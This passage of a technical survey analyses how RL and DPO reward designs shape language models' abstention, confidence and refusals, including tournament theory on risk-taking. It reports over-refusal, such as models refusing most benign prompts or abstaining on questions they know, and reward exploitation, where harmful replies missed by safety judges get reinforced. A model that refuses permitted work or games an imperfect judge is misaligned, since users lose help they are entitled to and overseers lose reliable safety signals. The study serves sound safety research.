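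The complaint has more force when one sample contains a reason for doubt that the others lack. This can happen when a model reasons before answering, because its reasoning can differ between samples. Suppose seven samples give a politician's birth year directly, while the reasoning in the eighth turns up two politicians with the same name, and a guess would have only a 30% chance of being correct. At that point, abstaining earns 0.8 and guessing earns 0.3 on average, so abstaining is the right decision regardless of what the other seven samples did.

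If the other seven responses are all correct and training subtracts only the group mean, the abstention gets −0.175. A guess in its place would get −0.61 on average. Over many samples, the policy learns to abstain after that line of reasoning because guessing is penalized more, but it also learns to reason that way less often because both numbers are negative.

Dividing by the standard deviation reverses this result. When seven samples tie and one falls below them, the division removes the size of the gap, so the lowest sample gets −2.65 whether it is an abstention or a wrong guess. A right guess gets 0, because all eight samples then tie. A guess with a 30% chance of success therefore averages −1.85, which is better than abstaining. In such groups the choice of 0.8 has no effect, and the policy again faces a right-or-wrong reward. Most groups are like this on questions that the policy nearly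 always gets right, so Zeng and colleagues' complaint is justified there.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, find a similar distortion when almost every sample abstains. If only one sample in a group of eight answers, it gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, however large the penalty for errors. The policy is therefore pushed toward answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 4.5 is meant to set that threshold at 82%, but full GRPO would encourage answers to questions the policy gets right only 60% or 70% of the time. In groups of two this happens at every abstention rate, because dividing by the group's standard deviation preserves which sample scored higher but not by how much.

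A developer who wants the threshold to hold should therefore omit the division. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) omits it when teaching models to abstain with a reward of 0.85, on the grounds that the size of the reward would otherwise cancel out.

### Scoring abstentions separately

UCPO keeps the division but takes abstentions out of the comparison. It normalizes right and wrong answers among themselves, then gives every abstention the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

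[W / (U + W)] · (1 − U) − [R / (R + W)] · U

where R, W and U are the shares of the group that are right, wrong and abstaining. The first term raises the reward for abstaining when the policy makes many errors, and the second lowers it when the policy abstains often despite being accurate. UCPO discards groups that lack either a right or a wrong answer, which removes the case of seven right answers and one abstention.

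For the group with six right answers, one wrong and one abstention, the multiplier is 0.33 and a right answer's advantage is 0.41, so the abstention gets about +0.13 instead of a penalty. For the group with four right and three wrong it gets about +0.51. (Zeng and colleagues make two further adjustments for small groups, which these figures leave out.)

UCPO no longer has a fixed threshold, so a developer cannot set the accuracy at which the model should start answering, which a ternary reward would allow in principle. If 75% of a policy's answers are correct, an abstention gets a positive advantage when abstentions make up a tenth of the samples and a negative one when they make up half.

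Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with groups of eight sampled responses, and compared UCPO with GRPO under a right-or-wrong reward and under fixed abstention rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of answered questions that the model got right. The second is an F1 score, which also falls when the model abstains too much.

| Tasks and model | GRPO, right-or-wrong | GRPO, abstention earns 0.5 | UCPO |
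|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen | 75.6 / 75.1 | 76.7 / 74.8 | 79.6 / 75.9 |
| Math, Llama | 20.1 / 20.1 | 24.9 / 9.0 | 28.5 / 22.7 |
| General, Qwen | 73.5 / 73.0 | 77.0 / 72.6 | 79.7 / 70.8 |
| General, Llama | 49.3 / 49.3 | 56.6 / 45.3 | 58.6 / 43.1 |

UCPO made answers more reliable in all four comparisons. On math it did so without lowering F1, but on general-knowledge questions its F1 was below that of plain GRPO for both models, and Llama abstained on 47% of them. Whether that is too much abstention depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which F1 does not measure.

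On math, the fixed rewards failed in opposite ways for the two models. Qwen hardly ever abstained under any of them, while Llama's abstentions rose to 100% of training samples at rewards of 0.5 and above. The threshold rule predicts most of this. Qwen initially solved about 75% of the math test problems and Llama about 19%, so a 50% threshold favors answering for Qwen and abstaining for Llama. No single reward could have produced moderate abstention in both. However, the rule does not predict that Llama would also abstain on the problems it could usually solve.

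According to *TIAR* (2026), when the reward is adjusted to each question within an ordinary group, raising the abstention reward on hard questions also raises the group mean, which lowers the advantage of the right answers that the policy most needs to learn from. In a test, this design lowered accuracy by 0.76% compared with TruthRL's fixed reward and improved a measure of appropriate abstention by only 0.15%.

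### Results at different abstention rewards

TruthRL's main version gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Averaged over four factual benchmarks with retrieved documents, it reduced Llama's wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% and raised its right answers from 37.7% to 44.4%. The version with a right-or-wrong reward got 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong. Compared with that version, the three-valued reward led to about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time. It abstained on only 2.7% of grade-school math problems, which it was not trained on, so it had not learned to abstain everywhere.

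Wei and colleagues explain these results by sorting groups into two kinds, and they count any group with an abstention and at least one right answer as penalizing abstention. This category is too broad. A group with one right answer, two wrong answers and one abstention has a mean of −0.25, so the abstention gets +0.25 rather than a penalty.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of abstention rewards. It trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I Don't Know" added as an option. As in TruthRL, right answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1, so the threshold for answering is (1 + r)/2, where r is the abstention reward. The table compares its results with those from a smaller test that Wei and colleagues ran on CRAG.

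| Model | Abstention reward | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B | −0.5 | 25% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Granite 2B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% | 46% | 7% |
| Granite 2B | 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Granite 2B | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 4B | −0.5 | 25% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen 4B | 0 | 50% | 56% | 27% | 16% |
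| Qwen 4B | 0.3 | 65% | 48% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama 8B (TruthRL) | −0.5 | 25% | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| Llama 8B (TruthRL) | 0 | 50% | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Llama 8B (TruthRL) | 0.5 | 75% | 51% | 16% | 34% |

Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right, and its abstentions jumped from 7% to 78% as the threshold passed that figure. Qwen started at 67.5%, above every threshold in the test, and its abstentions rose more gradually. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but Granite's jump is far too large to be noise. The best abstention reward for one model can work badly for another, so a developer should measure the starting policy's accuracy before choosing the reward.

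Wei and colleagues conclude from their three runs that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best. But they score each model by its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones, which is exactly what a reward of 0 trains for. If each abstention also earns half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The choice of reward therefore has to depend on how much harm an error does in use.

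The rule also depends on the policy sometimes abstaining. On competition math problems, Granite abstained in only 0.03% of its samples before training. With so few abstentions to reinforce, reinforcement learning left the rate at zero and produced 66% right answers and 34% wrong ones. Jha and colleagues also trained a version that they first fine-tuned on data in which "I don't know" had replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, this version was right on 35%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. They present this as halving the original model's errors while losing about 10 points of accuracy. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, though, it produced 31 fewer right answers per hundred and only 8 fewer wrong ones.

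Finally, the threshold applies to accuracy as the grader measures it. Suppose a policy is right 70% of the time and a lenient grader also passes 60% of its wrong answers. Its measured accuracy is 88%, so answering earns more on average than an abstention reward of 0.85, even though the policy's true accuracy is below 85%. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* found this pattern with a Qwen model on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. Trained against an answer key, the model abstained on 38% of questions and was wrong on 16%. Trained with a lenient language model as the judge, it abstained on 17% and was wrong on 33%.

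### How abstention spreads to known questions

Che and colleagues offer an explanation for why policies stop answering even the questions they know. If a policy answers with probability p, the gradient on the logit for answering versus abstaining is p(1 − p) times the expected gain from answering. Once p has fallen to 0.001, the gradient is almost zero, even on questions where answering would increase the expected reward. The drift penalty is meant to pull the policy back toward its starting behavior, but its gradient contains the same p(1 − p) factor and vanishes too.

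This alone would not stop a model from answering questions it knows, because on those the gradient initially favors answering. But the model uses shared parameters across questions. If the training questions are hard enough that answering all of them would lose points overall, the many losing questions lower the model's tendency to answer on every question, including those it knows. In the mathematical model that Che and colleagues analyze, a policy with a separate logit for each question does not collapse.

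The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less on 500 held-out easier questions. When forced to respond, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right, so it had not lost the ability to answer them. In a control run, the researchers set the reward advantages from the hard questions to zero, and the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result. The method did not divide by the standard deviation, so that division cannot have caused the drop. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

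The speed of the collapse may not carry over to ordinary training, because Che and colleagues built the mixture to satisfy their own condition and the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. They suggest that TruthRL avoided the collapse because answering every question may not have lost points on its training data. That explanation fits Llama with retrieved documents, which began with more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG. It fits Qwen2.5-7B without retrieval less well, since that model began with 31% right and 48% wrong, and after TruthRL it still answered a third of the questions, about three quarters of them correctly.

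A developer can watch for the problem by tracking how often the policy answers questions when it demonstrably knows the answers. The average reward doesn't reveal the problem, because it rises toward zero as the policy stops answering.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach requires an answer to every question along with a stated confidence, and leaves the decision to abstain until the model is in use. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. If c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

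y − (c − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 0.9 gives an average score of −0.27, and stating 0.3 gives +0.09. The best confidence to state is the true probability p, which gives an average score of p². Because p² grows with p, the policy also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right. These incentives hold if the policy maximizes its expected score, but a reward for the best score in a group would favor exaggerated confidence.

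A hesitant answer can still get a negative advantage under RLCR. If every answer in a group is right, one with a stated confidence of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.84, less than the 0.99 for answers stated at 0.9. When the answer is wrong, the reward is −0.36 at a confidence of 0.6 and −0.81 at 0.9. If such answers are right 60% of the time, the honest report of 0.6 therefore has a higher average reward, 0.36 compared with 0.27.

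Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B base model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They first removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create real uncertainty. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A right-or-wrong reward gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other datasets, the right-or-wrong reward raised the calibration error from the base model's 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21 with slightly higher accuracy. So rewarding only correctness made the model's confidence less trustworthy even on questions unlike those in training, and the extra term in RLCR's reward prevented this. An error of 0.21 is still large for setting a precise confidence threshold on unfamiliar questions.

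Che and colleagues favor this approach because stating a confidence, unlike abstaining, cannot remove the training signal. They recommend weighting correctness more heavily than the Brier score, whereas RLCR weights them equally. With equal weights, the policy earns p², which is nearly flat when p is near zero, so it gains little by improving on questions it almost always gets wrong. In their experiment with the heavier weight, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the easier questions when they applied the threshold afterward. However, they read its confidence from its internal activations and did not test confidence stated in words.

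### Raters and reward models

Comparing outputs implies a threshold for when to answer rather than abstain, even though it doesn't assign abstention a value. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Suppose a judge applies that order perfectly and the reward is the win rate. An abstention then beats wrong answers, loses to right ones and ties with other abstentions. Its advantage is half the share of wrong answers minus half the share of right ones, which is negative whenever the policy is right more often than wrong. The threshold is 50% however serious an error is, because a ranking doesn't record how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

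Raters who like confidence lower it further. If a confident wrong answer beats an abstention with probability h, and right answers always do, the threshold becomes

(1 − 2h) / (2 − 2h)

At h = 0.25 it is 33%, and at h = 0.5 it is zero, where the judge's reward is the same as the right-or-wrong reward.

Evidence of such a preference goes back at least to 2024, when Zhou and colleagues examined preference data used to train language models and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty (*Relying on the Unreliable*). The same year, Leng and colleagues used reward models to score responses with confidence ratings attached. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), they found that otherwise identical responses scored higher when the stated confidence was higher.

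Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, show that the problem persists in newer reward models. They tested five, including the model that then led RewardBench 2, a standard ranking. For each question, they compared a plain statement of an answer with the same answer after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should score the plain version higher when the answer is right and the hedged version higher when it is wrong. All five scored the plain version significantly higher even when the answer was wrong. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Under full GRPO, even a slight bias of this kind matters because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small gaps in score.

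Fein and colleagues also found a partial remedy that takes little compute. They averaged the reward model's internal activations for hedged and for plain answers, took the difference as a direction representing hedging, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. This reduced the bias in all five models and left their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. The corrected models still tended to prefer plain answers on questions they had ranked correctly, and preferred hedged ones where they had been wrong. The remedy may have side effects, since *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias can redirect training pressure toward others. Fein and colleagues did not train policies on the corrected scores, so it is unknown how much more honest the resulting models would be.

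Their test covers hedged answers, but a scorer might treat a full abstention differently. A developer can measure this by pairing abstentions with confident wrong answers to the same questions and counting how often the wrong answer wins, which gives h. If the reward model outputs numbers and training does not divide by the standard deviation, the developer can use the average scores of wrong answers, abstentions and right answers as w, u and r in the threshold formula. If abstentions score below wrong answers on average, the threshold is negative, and training will discourage "I don't know" even on questions that the policy always gets wrong.

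## Checking how the signal treats safe refusals

Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's email account, and the policy produces two replies. One declines in a single sentence, and the other also says that such access is illegal. Both are sound refusals, but if the rater cannot declare a tie, one is recorded as the worse output, and DPO trains the policy to make it less likely relative to the other. Training on pairs like this has made models refuse less, even though the policy is only learning to prefer one good refusal to another.

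### Likelihood displacement

DPO can make even the preferred output less likely, an effect that Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other outputs. The displacement is benign if those outputs are as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their smallest experiment used one prompt at a time, each asking the model to agree or disagree with a statement in one word. After some ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred word, they ran DPO with "No" preferred to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In Gemma-2B, "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and "yes" again gained. A larger fall isn't necessarily more harmful. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but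 variants such as lowercase "yes" replaced it.

This happens because of how a model scores words. It represents the text so far as a vector, and each word's logit is the inner product of that vector with the word's own vector. DPO moves the text vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", so whatever the two words have in common cancels out. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, negativity and emphasis, and "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −0.5). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), which has no negativity component. If the word vectors stay fixed, moving the text vector by that difference changes the logits by 0 for "No", −1 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes".

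| Word | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| No | 65% | 56% |
| Never | 5% | 1.6% |
| Yes | 30% | 43% |

The loss has gone down because "No" is now 35 times as likely as "Never", up from 13 times, but the model is closer to giving the opposite answer.

### Training on pairs of refusals

Razin and colleagues found the same failure in safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. The researchers ranked refusals above compliant responses and used a separate reward model to break ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

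After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain this, because the training aimed only at refusal. The reward model's preferences cannot explain it either, since breaking ties at random gave similar results. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of compliant responses, so a developer needs to look for both kinds of pair.

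To find the pairs responsible, they derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the positions of the preferred response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. The score was tested on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by training on sets of 512 pairs from five levels of similarity. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell. Edit distance, which compares the wording directly, did not predict the fall, so a developer cannot find these pairs by looking for similar text.

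In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than the usual remedy, a supervised loss that directly raises the preferred response's probability. This is probably because filtering removes the misleading pairs, while the supervised loss counteracts them but leaves them in the data. Pairs whose two responses were of the same type tended to have the highest scores, so the remaining pairs are more likely to contrast a refusal with a compliant response.

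However, the filter discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Collecting more distinct responses may be a better option, since training on human-labeled responses from a range of models caused no displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical problem, and treats near-identical pairs as noisy evidence about what people want.

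Displacement does not always make a model comply with harmful requests. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight base models on a safety preference dataset. DPO clearly lowered the likelihood of preferred responses in the Gemma-2 run they tracked. Yet across the eight models, those trained with DPO strongly resisted harmful requests, and they also refused more harmless ones. Their own method penalizes the model for moving the probability of either the preferred or the rejected response away from its starting value. Models trained this way were nearly as safe as those trained with DPO, without the extra refusals. A falling likelihood is a warning that probability is moving to other responses, and a developer has to sample from the trained model to find out which ones.

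### Penalizing near-misses in GRPO

GRPO trains on fresh samples instead of fixed pairs, but it can have a related problem. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers per math problem and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they restored the original model, made one GRPO update, and measured the change in the likelihood of the right answers. On some problems it barely rose, and on others it fell. When they removed the negative advantages, it usually rose much more.

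The worst cases involved wrong responses that were almost right. One problem asked how many odd primes are below 30. A wrong response listed the primes correctly, but dropped 29 in a later step and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO gives every token of that response the same negative advantage, including the reasoning it shares with correct responses. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that use search tools, and adds that wrong responses do more damage when the model assigns them low probability.

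Dropping all negative advantages lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five math benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty only on the tokens that most hurt the right answers, which raised accuracy to 41.9%. The gain was larger for a 3-billion-parameter model, from 33.9% to 36.3%.

These experiments tested math, not refusals, and measured likelihoods after single updates, whose effects may not persist over a whole run. Still, the mechanism could plausibly affect safety training. If a reply opens like a refusal and then gives harmful details, GRPO penalizes the opening too. If the reward grades style or helpfulness, one sound refusal can also score above the group mean and another below it. A pass/fail safety score would give both the same reward.

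### When the judge passes a harmful reply

Groups that mix refusals with compliance carry a different risk, because one wrong safety score can reverse the update. Suppose the policy samples eight replies to a harmful request, and each reward is a safety score of 0 or 1 plus a helpfulness score between 0 and 1. Seven replies are refusals and earn 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 each. The eighth is harmful, but the judge wrongly rates it safe, so it earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

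The group mean is 1.2, so each refusal has an advantage of −0.1 and the harmful reply has +0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.26, gives −0.38 and +2.65. The update therefore lowers the probability of all seven acceptable replies and raises that of the only unacceptable one. If the judge had caught the harmful reply, its reward would have been 0.9, and the scaled advantages would have been +0.38 for each refusal and −2.65 for the harmful reply.

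Over many groups, the result depends on how often the judge misses a harmful reply. The abstention threshold from the previous section applies here too, with refusing in place of abstaining and a harmful reply being missed in place of being right. Suppose a caught harmful reply gets a reward of w, a refusal u and a missed harmful reply r. Then, before any division by the standard deviation, harmful compliance has a higher average reward than refusal when the judge's miss rate is above (u − w)/(r − w). The helpfulness scores in this table are illustrative.

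| Reward on a harmful request | Caught (w) | Refusal (u) | Missed (r) | Miss rate above which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plus helpfulness | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 20% |
| Ten times safety, plus helpfulness | 0.9 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 92% |
| Safety times helpfulness, bare refusal | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 11% |
| Safety times helpfulness, informative refusal | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 67% |
| Safety only | 0 | 1 | 1 | never |

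Dividing by the standard deviation overrides most of these choices, as it does with abstention. With one harmful reply among seven equally rewarded refusals, the threshold becomes 50% in every row except the last, where a missed harmful reply can only tie with the refusals.

Safety judges miss harmful responses often enough to matter. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial safety judge, on human-labeled responses. It confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, or 11.2%, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two open safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, confidently missed 10.9% and 12.4%. An average of 11% is below most of the thresholds in the table, but the misses are not spread evenly. Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of the 30 responses that Jev missed, and would have missed only about three if their errors were independent. Where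 the miss rate for one kind of harmful reply is close to 100%, any reward for helpfulness will favor that kind over a refusal.

Lee and colleagues also used the judge to train two models with GRPO. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the judge's estimated probability of harm, with no credit for helpfulness, so a harmful reply that the judge missed earned little more than a refusal. Measured by a second classifier, the amount of harm that the judge confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, clearly in seven. Harm that the judge could detect mostly fell faster, so the remaining harm was concentrated in replies the judge missed. When they replaced the probability with a yes/no verdict from the same judge, the amount of harm it passed grew in both runs. Adding a stronger judge may not help much, because none of the language models they tried as judges, including frontier models, caught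 more than one of ten confident misses that people had identified.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about imperfect judges. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, they argue that GRPO will still push in a helpful direction if the reward model ranks the outputs correctly. But that condition fails when the reward model misses a harmful reply. Their reward could also rank a harmful reply above a safe refusal when every score is accurate, because it averages scores for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. A refusal with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 1 would average 0.65, while a harmful reply with 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would average about 0.73. Their models improved on all four scores, but the scores came from the same reward model used in training, so the results cannot rule out this misranking.

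### When a refusal should lose

Some refusals deserve a negative advantage. Many requests have both innocent and harmful uses, and a reply that helps with the safe part is better than one that declines everything. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a request for the electrical specifications to set off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned when to refuse, answered a neutrally worded version in full and refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the figures and pointed the user to safety standards, licensed professionals and the manufacturer's data sheets.

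OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward of safety times helpfulness, and counted good explanations and safe alternatives as helpful. If a bare refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and a safe partial answer scores 0.6, the refusal correctly falls below their average. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of replies safe from the version trained with this reward, against 87% from the version trained to refuse. They found the version trained with this reward more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Automated grading found that version slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though its failures tended to be less severe.

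The same preference can go into DPO pairs. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) ranks informative, safe answers above terse refusals. It discards a prompt if no sampled answer is safe, because the preferred answer could otherwise be harmful. The pairs also have to come from requests where a safe partial answer exists, because the model uses the same parameters for clearly harmful requests and may refuse those less often too.

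Rewarding safety alone leads to the opposite failure, needless refusal. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training the model Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts only, with a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for anything else. In the mode without step-by-step reasoning, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, so if that rate covers all of them, the model refused at least 64% of the benign prompts. The training method compares groups of responses, but the result can be explained without that comparison, because refusing was the surest way to earn the reward and no benign prompts in training discouraged it.

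A second version used a helpfulness score as the reward, capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe responses. Refusals fell to 5.3%. One judge rated 98.1% of the responses safe and a stricter one 86.5%, compared with 64.7% and 47.5% before training. Under this reward, a refusal scores higher than a harmful reply that the judge catches but lower than any reply that it passes, even when refusing is the best response. If passed replies score around zero for helpfulness, harmful compliance earns a higher average reward than refusing once the judge misses more than half of the harmful replies.

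### Measuring both failures

A model that refuses everything will score perfectly on a test of harmful requests. *DOG-DPO* (2026) checks for this by also testing its models on XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report rates of harmful replies and needless refusals for four reasoning models. The table gives harmful replies as a percentage on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and needless refusals as a percentage on the safe XSTest prompts. Beacon is their modified version of GRPO.

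| Model | Harmful replies: before | GRPO | Beacon | Needless refusals: before | GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2 | 32.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 | 27.7 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3 | 18.8 | 20.9 | 0.4 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

GRPO reduced harmful replies most on the last model, but that model also began refusing a quarter of the safe prompts. Qwen3-4B appears to have improved slightly with no drawback, but its harmful replies rose from 8.3% to 32.0% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. One test with harmful requests and one with safe requests are therefore not enough.

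Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining harm partly to tied rewards. If a policy replies safely to a request only 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight replies will contain at least one safe reply. In the other groups every reply is unsafe, so a pass/fail reward gives them all the same score and the policy learns nothing from them.

Beacon adds safe reference answers for the model to imitate on harmful prompts, so it has a safe example to learn from even when all its own samples are unsafe. For Qwen3-8B, this roughly doubled the share of safe replies sampled in training but also raised needless refusals from 10.2% to 14.4%. Two further changes reduced these refusals. The first scores replies to harmful prompts on safety alone, and replies to benign prompts on either safety or the average of safety, usefulness and honesty, whichever is lower, so a safe but useless refusal gets a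 low score. The second keeps the model close to its starting behavior on benign prompts only. Each change alone reduced needless refusals to about 7%, and both together reduced them to 1.2%.

*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) reports reducing both failures differently, by training a second model to give feedback on draft replies and rewarding that model for how much the replies improve.

The classifier that measures these rates can make the same mistakes as the judge that supplied the reward. The harmful-reply figures in the table come from Llama-Guard-3, which missed about one harmful response in nine in tests by Lee and colleagues. Chen and colleagues therefore had people label the Qwen3-8B results as well. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests and XSTest, the human-labeled error rate was 16.8% for GRPO and 1.9% for Beacon, close to the classifier's 15.5% and 1.9%.

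## Predicting risk-taking from the way ranks are rewarded

A reliable answer can also earn less reward than a risky one. Suppose a policy can write a program in two ways. One always produces working code that runs at a moderate speed. The other produces much faster code three times in ten and broken code otherwise. If training rewards only the best of eight samples, the second way can earn more reward even though it usually fails. That would make the policy risk-seeking, meaning that it prefers more varied results even when their average quality is the same or lower. Economists' models of tournaments predict which payment rules encourage this kind of risk-taking.

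### Effort and luck

The standard model comes from Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1981. Two workers compete for a winner's prize W₁ and a loser's prize W₂. Each worker's output is μ + ε, where μ is the worker's effort (Lazear and Rosen had investment in skill in mind) and ε is luck. The higher output wins, whatever the margin. In equilibrium, where neither worker can gain by changing strategy alone, effort satisfies

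C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0)

C′(μ) is the cost of a little more effort. g(0) is the probability density of a tie in luck, which matters because a little more effort changes the outcome only when the contest is close. If luck follows a normal distribution, doubling its standard deviation halves g(0), so the employer has to double the gap between the prizes to get the same effort. Lazear and Rosen prove that, with the right gap, risk-neutral workers put in the same effort as they would if paid in proportion to output.

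Lazear and Rosen took the amount of luck as given and left workers' influence over it "for some other occasion". Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let contestants choose the spread of their results as well as the average, and found that the only equilibrium combines excessive risk with low effort. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) explains why. A wider spread makes differences in effort matter less, so both contestants can work less hard and each still wins half the time. Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the most moderate output instead of the highest.

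This result has limited relevance to training, because the contestants gamble to save effort. A policy has no effort to save unless the reward penalizes effort, for example by penalizing long answers.

### The share of contestants who win

Contestants can have a reason to gamble even when effort is no burden. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) shows that contestants do better with a riskier performance when fewer than half of them win, and with a safer one when more than half do.

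Suppose eight contestants have results that spread symmetrically around the same average, and one of them switches to a sure result at that average. If only the best wins, that contestant now wins only when all seven rivals fall below the average, which happens one time in 128, or 0.8%, compared with 12.5% before the switch. Switching to an enormous spread instead would raise the chance to almost half. If everyone but the worst wins, the contestant loses only 0.8% of the time with the sure result and almost half the time with the enormous spread. If exactly four of the eight win, the contestant wins half the time with either choice.

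The advantage of gambling disappears once everyone gambles, since eight contestants who take the same risk each win one time in eight. But Gaba and colleagues find that, when there are few winners, taking more risk is the best response whatever the others do, so nobody gains by being the only one to stop. They also find that contestants should try to make their results less correlated with their rivals' when winners are few, and more correlated when winners are many. *Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) confirmed in a laboratory test that people take more risk when a smaller share of contestants win.

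### The equilibrium with unrestricted gambles

Symmetric spreads exclude some important gambles, such as a small chance of a very good result or a small chance of a very bad one. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) lets each of n contestants choose any distribution of results with no negative values and a fixed mean m. Prizes run from v₁ for the worst result to vₙ for the best. The equilibrium can be derived in four steps.

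1. No single result can have a positive probability. If every rival produced exactly 10, a contestant could aim for 10.1 with a probability of 99% and accept 0 otherwise. The mean would still be about 10, and this contestant would beat everyone 99% of the time.
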